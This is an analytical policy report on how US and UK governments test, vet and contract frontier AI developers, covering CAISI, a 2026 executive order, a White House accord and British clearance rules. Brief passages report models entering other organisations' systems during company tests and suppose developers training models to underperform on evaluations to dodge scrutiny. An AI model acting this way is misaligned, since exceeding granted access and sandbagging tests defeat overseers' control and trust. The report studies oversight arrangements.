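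3. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that separate a worrying conversation from a harmless one, in a form it could share with the company.
4. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial conversations and to build a classifier, a program that sorts real conversations into the two groups.
5. Anthropic began running the classifier on Claude's traffic.

The fourth step avoided two obstacles. The agency could not give Anthropic classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations with the agency.

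Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying test conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. A small test with no false alarms is weak evidence that they will be rare in use. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such conversations would have had about a 5% chance of flagging none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million innocent questions about reactors or medical isotopes would produce 30,000 false alarms. Anthropic did see false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. It used a second check that reads related conversations together to filter them out.

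The example shows how a company can benefit from secrets it never learns. It also shows that the company has to trust the agency, because it cannot check the agency's claim that a model is safe or that a particular answer is dangerous.

### Where the model runs

The developer wants to keep its unreleased model secret, and the testers want to keep their questions secret, since a list of precise questions about a weapon would reveal what the government considers important. Which of them takes on more risk depends on whose computer the test runs on.

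| Where the test takes place | What it protects | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The weights stay where they are | The developer could see the questions, so testers cannot use classified ones |
| A classified government network | The questions stay secret | The government holds a copy of the weights |
| A cloud provider's classified data centre | The questions stay secret, and the government needs no copy of its own | Both sides depend on a third company and its cleared staff |

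Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing of the three companies' models would take place in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, so some of it may happen on unclassified systems.

### The testing office as a target

If a developer's servers are too well defended, a thief can look elsewhere for a copy of its model. A government office that holds unreleased models from five rival companies would be an obvious target, particularly if some of those models no longer refuse any requests.

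In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter Energy Department systems, including some at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear knowledge. The breach was part of a campaign that Microsoft attributed to Chinese groups. The department said the effect was small, and there is no public evidence that the hackers reached classified data.

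A test site that holds a model's weights needs to protect them at least as well as the developer does, or the test lowers the model's security. Testers would have to keep a record of who used their copies and delete them afterwards. Staff working on one company's model should not see a rival's, and the testing office needs rules for people who leave to join a developer. A test result that describes how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker even without the weights.

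Companies also need to know what the government might do with a model besides test it. A model that finds unknown software flaws would help the NSA break into foreign networks as well as defend American ones. A developer could reasonably ask for a promise that testers will not use its model in operations and will report the flaws the model finds to whoever can repair them.

### The executive order of June 2026

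President Trump put some of these protections into an executive order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, makes early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The agencies and developers who work out the details decide what counts as "appropriate". The order also created the Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws.

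The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. For a developer that chooses to take part, the route runs as follows:

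1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is over the threshold.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include companies that run essential services and want to find their own weaknesses first.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

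The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the terms. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). For a company that releases a new model every four months, 90 days is three-quarters of the time between releases, compared with a quarter for 30 days.

The threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer. The two arrangements also overlap awkwardly, because the Commerce Department has named CAISI as industry's main contact for testing, but under the order the NSA makes the key decision and the Commerce Department is only among those consulted.

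The order explicitly bars using these provisions to require a licence or permit for new models. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray saw the order as a notable turn towards pre-release evaluation for an administration that had mostly been removing rules (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

### A rulebook that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, about two months after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

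Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on published questions, or to do badly if a low score meant avoiding scrutiny. Publishing the procedure would not create this risk. The government could disclose who applies for a test, how long it takes and how a developer can dispute the result, just as it publishes its rules for granting security clearances without publishing anyone's file.

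Smaller developers have the most to lose from a secret procedure. The government helps choose who gets early access to powerful models, and critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that it may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged Trump to release the framework's text.

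### The White House accord

The order deals with what a model can do when it is nearly ready for release. It would not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. It covers training as well as deployment, and commits each company to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

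- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it enters systems it should not;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

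It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
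| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to have its independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. They are also due to start a month before the companies have to settle their minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. Each company chooses its auditor and writes its own standards, whereas a financial auditor works from accounting rules that the client did not write. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that a company had met a very low standard.

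### What the companies have done so far

The testing agreements and the accord cover different groups of companies.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI, as of May 2026 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | No |
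| Meta | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Yes |

The gap for Meta and Nvidia matters because both have released models whose weights anyone can download. A company can fix a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for models with downloadable weights.

So far, the companies have signed the accord, attended the December meeting and agreed to the dates. The first deadline is still to come. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep their promises, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Anthropic's agreement to let METR investigate its test incidents is the closest thing to an outside review already under way, but it covers one set of failures, not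 the company's controls in general.

### A small office close to the White House

In April 2026, CAISI's new director lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Officials have renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has also stopped publishing its reports, which led to questions from Congress in August.

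The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million, which would roughly match the British budget.

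In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could help the agency, since testers who work near the president's advisers may find it easier to get funding and attention. But critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

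An official who wanted to delay a company's model could also ask for more tests, and the company would find it hard to refuse if it hoped for government contracts. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum calling it a security risk, is a vice-chair of the task force that now oversees the accord, though nothing public suggests that he has used the position against Anthropic. The dispute over Anthropic's contract terms had already affected an agency that helped make Claude safer. The National Nuclear Security Administration paused work that used the model because of Trump's ban in February.

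Publishing results would be the best protection against both kinds of pressure. If CAISI released at least a short summary of each evaluation, outsiders could see whether it treated companies alike, and officials would find it harder to bury a bad result or invent one.

### Would a law have worked better?

Voluntary access has been quick. CAISI completed its first 40 evaluations in about 20 months, and the White House wrote its framework in two months. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Congress had a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in the week of the executive order. A law can take far longer to have any effect. CMMC, for example, took six years to reach contracts.

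Companies may also share more with testers who are not regulators. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards and lets its engineers talk freely with the testers gives them far more than a law could easily compel. It would have reason to share less if any flaw they found could lead to a fine.

However, some of the speed came from asking for little. The 30 days are optional, a company can release a model that fails, and the next president could cancel the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Trahan complaining that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. A company in a close race also has the strongest reason to skip the test when its model is most advanced, because waiting 30 days gives an advantage to any competitor that doesn't wait.

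Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to make the executive order's protections compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That proposal may still have merit even though a developer that already submits to testing has a commercial interest in its rivals being tested too.

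A law could require testing without making release depend on official approval. Car makers in the United States certify that their own new cars meet federal safety standards, and can sell them without waiting for approval. The regulator buys cars, crash-tests them, publishes the results and can order a recall. Congress could similarly require the largest developers to give CAISI access to their models for a fixed period, and let its staff choose the tests and change them as models improve. Recalls would not work for models whose weights are free to download, because they would not reach the copies. For those models, Congress would have to decide whether a serious test failure should be able to stop the release.

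## How the United Kingdom vets and contracts technology companies

Britain buys most of its advanced AI from American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, and no British-owned company trains general-purpose models that match the best American ones. The British government therefore has to vet suppliers whose owners, data centres and senior engineers are mostly abroad, and it has far less money than the Pentagon to influence them.

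### Approving a company and its premises

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can have any access to classified information. Britain asks for one only if the company will keep material classified SECRET or above at its own site. The ministry's security office for industry, the Industry Security Assurance Centre, handles these clearances for defence contracts. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) sets out the process:

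1. A sponsor asks for the clearance, since a company cannot request its own. The sponsor can be a British government body, a company that already has clearance, NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain.
2. The centre checks the company's ownership, directors and reliability.
3. A security adviser reviews the site and tells the company what to improve.
4. The centre grants the clearance, and only then can the buyer award the contract.
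5. Inspectors return every two years if the site holds SECRET material, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET.

A company can bid without a clearance, and officials are not allowed to favour bidders that already have one. The centre charges nothing, but the company pays for any alterations to its buildings and computers. If the centre refuses a clearance, it may not be able to tell the company why.

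At least half of the company's board must be British nationals who live in Britain. Dual nationals count, and if the board is evenly split, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry can insist on a British majority where a site will hold very large amounts of classified material. Officials also examine who owns the company, which must report any acquisition that raises a foreign shareholder's stake to 5% or more. The guidance has no equivalent of the graduated remedies used in the United States, where a controlling foreign owner may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with security clearance. An American AI developer could therefore qualify through a British subsidiary with a suitable board, provided officials are satisfied that the parent cannot use its control to harm British security.

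A cleared company may not advertise its status and may disclose it only to the government and other cleared suppliers, because the information could attract spies to the site. This is sensible for a factory that makes missile parts, but it deprives a start-up of a selling point and makes it hard for investors to check which AI companies are cleared.

A second approval, Industry Personnel Security Assurance, suits companies whose staff work with classified material only in government buildings. It lets a company sponsor its own employees for vetting and makes it responsible for looking after them once they are cleared. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) does not require the company to hold anything classified, and the UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) requires only one British director living in Britain. A small AI company can therefore send engineers to a defence site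 without building a secure room or changing half its board.

### Vetting the staff

All government staff and many contractors go through a basic check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. The main levels of national security vetting come after that. A Counter Terrorist Check covers people who work near likely targets. Security Check (SC) clearance gives regular access to SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) gives regular access to TOP SECRET material and includes a long interview about the applicant's private life.

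The British system differs most from the American one in who can be cleared. The United States reserves full clearances for its citizens. Britain normally requires a period of residence in the country, typically five years for SC and ten for DV, because investigators need records to check. Some posts, including that of security controller at a cleared site, are open only to British nationals. But a French or Indian researcher who has worked in London for six years can often get SC clearance, which widens the pool of candidates for an industry that recruits worldwide.

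Every applicant needs a registered sponsor, and UK Security Vetting returns applications without one (*United Kingdom Security Vetting sponsor*). If a company has no approval of its own but is a member of ADS, the trade association for aerospace, defence and security firms, ADS may sponsor its staff case by case (ADS, 2025).

Current processing times are hard to establish. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives the agency's targets as 25 days for 85% of routine SC cases and Counter Terrorist Checks, and 95 days for 85% of DV cases. Performance fell sharply in 2022, when only 7% of DV cases met the 95-day target in April and 15% of routine SC cases and Counter Terrorist Checks met the 25-day target in September.

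The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in November 2025 that the vetting service had stabilised and was consistently meeting its targets, according to Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). When an MP asked in April 2026 for the longest time a small company had waited, Jarvis repeated that the agency was meeting its targets but declined to give detailed figures (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). He did not restate the targets in either answer. One of the few other public figures is in the Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?*, which tells recruits that 75% of clearances take no more than 38 calendar days.

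If the 2023 targets still apply, Britain is much faster than the United States, where industry employees wait an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. The comparison somewhat overstates Britain's advantage, because the British targets exclude the slowest 15% of cases, while a few very long delays can raise the American averages. But the gap at the lower clearance level is too wide for this difference in measurement to explain all of it.

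| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who sponsors a company | A government body, a cleared company, NATO or an allied government | A government contracting office or a cleared contractor |
| Who sponsors a person | A government body, an approved employer or, for some firms, a trade association | Normally the employer |
| Who can be cleared | Mostly people with enough years of residence | Citizens, with limited access for some others |
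| Who pays | No fee for clearing a site; the company pays for improvements | No fee for the company, which pays for secure rooms and waiting staff |

### Cyber certification for defence suppliers

Britain introduced outside checks on its defence suppliers' cybersecurity at about the time the Pentagon was suspending its own. The Ministry of Defence designed the Defence Cyber Certification with IASME, a company that runs certification schemes. The rules behind it took effect on 3 December 2025, according to CyberSmart's *CSMv4 Is Live* (2026). IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four levels:

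| Level | Cyber risk of the work | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very low | 3 |
| 1 | Low to moderate | 101 |
| 2 | High | 139 |
| 3 | Substantial | 144 |

All levels also require Cyber Essentials, the government's basic certificate, and Levels 2 and 3 require a version with hands-on testing. No company can assess itself. An assessor first reads the company's account of how it meets each control, then checks whether it does so in practice. A certificate lasts three years, and the company must declare each year that nothing important has changed. A company that later wants a higher level has to start again, so one moving from Level 1 to Level 2 is assessed against all 139 controls.

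The British certificate covers everything an organisation needs in order to operate, including its work for other customers, whereas the American scheme (CMMC) covers the systems that handle the government's information. For AI, this is the most important difference between the two. A developer that could not run its business without the servers holding its model weights would have to include those servers in the British assessment.

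A foreign company may be able to avoid this, because IASME lets a large group certify only its British arm. Services the arm gets from its parent still count, but the company can treat them as coming from an outside supplier and provide evidence that they meet the controls. This might cover the American servers that handle British users' questions, but probably not the network on which the parent trains its next model.

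The certificate is still not strictly compulsory. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model*, the buying team sets a level for each contract based on its risk, and suppliers do the same for their subcontractors. A supplier can offer the certificate as proof that it meets the controls. One without it must submit an improvement plan, according to the ministry's *Cyber Improvement Plan (CIP)*. CyberSmart, which sells compliance services, warns that firms without a certificate risk losing defence work, but IASME says they can still bid.

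The ministry has asked all its industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026. Eleanor Fairford, its director of cyber defence and risk, announced the request in Defence Digital's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) and told suppliers to schedule any higher levels for their subcontractors after that date. Starting with three controls avoids the rush for assessors that threatened CMMC, but a supplier that meets the deadline will have shown very little about its defences.

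Companies pay for the assessment, and there is no standard price. *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026) reports a £2.4 million government fund to help small and medium-sized firms with the first step. If a certificate costs £400 and the whole fund goes on discounts, it would pay for 8,000 discounts. The scheme does not cut the cost of the 101 controls at Level 1, where a small company's expenses are likely to rise steeply.

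### The Strategic Defence Review and UK Defence Innovation

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 concluded that the Ministry of Defence bought technology too slowly. It proposed signing contracts within two years for major platforms such as ships, one year for significant upgrades, and three months for commercial technology that the forces could use quickly. It also called for spending at least 10% of the equipment budget on novel technology each year.

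The government accepted the recommendations and launched UK Defence Innovation in July 2025, with a protected budget of £400 million a year. The new body combined several innovation teams and was meant to take promising products from a first trial to a large order. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has a similar purpose and more than twice the budget.

The review left detailed spending decisions to a Defence Investment Plan, which was due in autumn 2025 but did not appear until the middle of 2026. In June the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, found that the plan's absence was "seriously undermining" modernisation and risked wasting the opportunities of new technology, as the UK Defence Journal reported. The committee was particularly concerned about small suppliers, according to Beyond the Vote's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026). Unlike a large contractor,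 which can live on existing orders for a year, a start-up waiting for its first order may run out of money.

Publication of the plan helped less than companies had hoped. Hill (2026), in *Industry relief over UK DIP tempered by lack of detail*, describes continuing concern about how the ministry would carry it out. Funding is also uncertain. The ministry's last published equipment plan, in 2023, exceeded its budget by £16.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan*. In December 2026 funding gaps remained even as the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, promised faster buying and more private finance (*Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance*, The Straits Times, 2026).

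Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026) reports that the ministry's top official told the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 that the new procurement routes were running and that early evidence showed faster contracting. This is the ministry's assessment of its own reform. Four months later, a House of Lords committee still wanted a "significant shift in the culture", with less fear of risk and an easier route for small firms, according to Forces News' *Want to be ready for war in 1,000 days?*. The National Audit Office plans to publish a study of drone procurement in spring 2027, which should give a more independent view of whether the ministry can buy fast-changing technology.

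### Agreements with American AI and cloud companies

The government has signed public memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They cover uses of AI in public services, investment in Britain, research, and cooperation on security. None is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything, so they involve much less commitment than the Pentagon's prototype agreements.

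The larger commitments are to cloud and data companies. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Britain's three main intelligence agencies would keep top secret material in an Amazon Web Services cloud located in Britain. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a system that runs in Britain without a connection to the public internet. The same month it agreed a partnership with Palantir, which promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. The ministry later gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding.

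An isolated cloud deals with one of the main worries about foreign suppliers, which is that American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. If British staff run the system and hold the encryption keys, the company can't hand over readable data or switch the system off remotely. But the software updates, replacement chips and new AI models still come from the United States, so isolation does much more to protect Britain's existing data than to guarantee that the system will be any good in three years.

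The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the public sector's dependence on technology companies in June 2026. Its report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as examples and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with the situation. The MPs called dependence on overseas technology a weakness that adversaries could exploit, and wanted truly sovereign alternatives.

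An American decision a few months before the report supports the committee's argument, though the risk in this case comes from an ally. In February 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop using Claude over a dispute that did not involve Britain. The order did not apply to British users, but a later president could restrict exports of a model, and a British ministry that relied on it would have no say in the decision.

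Replacing the American suppliers would be very expensive, however, and a weaker British model could leave the armed forces worse equipped than their enemies. American companies also supply services at a scale that British firms could not quickly match.

Britain could reduce the risk for much less money by making its suppliers easier to replace. It could store data in formats that any system can read, require each important application to work with at least two models, and keep a downloadable model on its own servers for emergencies. Ministers have also given departments more freedom to choose suppliers. Since June 2026 departments have been able to use a national security exemption in procurement law, according to Westminster Brief's *British Industry and Services* (2026). That will help only where a suitable British supplier exists.

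### How the AI Security Institute gets access to models

In frontier AI, Britain is strongest at testing models. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science and technology department. It studies whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether people can keep control of the models. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

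At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their launches.

Companies cooperate partly because the testing is useful to them. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop its products from helping with biological weapons. To find them, the testers used versions of the model without the usual refusals and saw internal details of the safeguards that an ordinary customer would have had to guess. The institute can also draw on government scientists and the cyber specialists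 at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose expertise companies cannot hire.

Another, less flattering explanation is that Labour promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and voluntary testing lets those developers argue that a law is unnecessary. The company also decides which version the testers see and for how long. If a developer in a hurry offered three days, the institute could complain in public, but it might then lose access to the next model.

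The institute needs staff whom the developers take seriously, and it has recruited some from those companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what a frontier developer pays. The institute therefore also relies on the appeal of public service and of seeing several companies' models.

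The institute's vetting rules also help. In its job advertisements, it has asked for the basic check, strongly preferred candidates who can pass a Counter Terrorist Check, and reserved higher clearances for particular roles. New researchers can start unclassified work within weeks. An office that required DV clearance for everyone would lose many foreign specialists and make other recruits wait months.

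Hiring from industry creates a conflict of interest, because a tester may judge a former employer's model or hope to work for that employer again. The institute cannot avoid this while so few people have the necessary experience, but it can stop staff from testing their former employers' models for a time and publish enough of its methods for outsiders to spot favourable treatment.

### What other countries could copy

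Much of the British system does not depend on the country's intelligence alliance with the United States. Any government could let companies sponsor staff for security clearance without clearing the companies' premises, or extend cyber certification to a supplier's whole organisation. Isolated American clouds are also available outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2025, Google agreed to supply one to the German armed forces' IT company.

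Britain's secrecy about vetting times is the part of its system least worth copying. Australia belongs to the same alliance, and its vetting agency, AGSVA, publishes average times for each level. Start-ups can plan around these figures, which reveal almost nothing useful to foreign spies. In the year to November 2026, the lowest level took 21 days on average against a target of 20, and the next level took 70 days, which matched its target.

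Clearing people by residence is harder for other countries to adopt in full. The United States often limits shared intelligence to citizens of named countries, so a French engineer with British clearance could work on British secrets but still be barred from American ones. Adopting the rule would cause fewer problems for a country that shares less intelligence with the United States.

The testing institute would be the hardest part for other governments to reproduce. They can pay good salaries and negotiate with developers, but few have an agency like GCHQ, whose expertise owes much to eighty years of cooperation with the United States. A smaller country could specialise in a field where it already has scientists, such as disease or industrial control systems, and offer developers tests they cannot get elsewhere.

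Visits between Britain and the United States that involve classified material require advance paperwork, despite the two countries' alliance. An American engineer with a valid clearance who needs access to such material at a British defence site must apply through the embassy, normally 20 working days ahead, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*. British visitors must allow about six weeks for the United States, compared with four for Germany. A company can avoid repeated delays by arranging a recurring visit, which covers any number of trips for up to a year. If it waits until its model fails on a secret network, it would have to request an emergency visit, which normally still takes ten working days.
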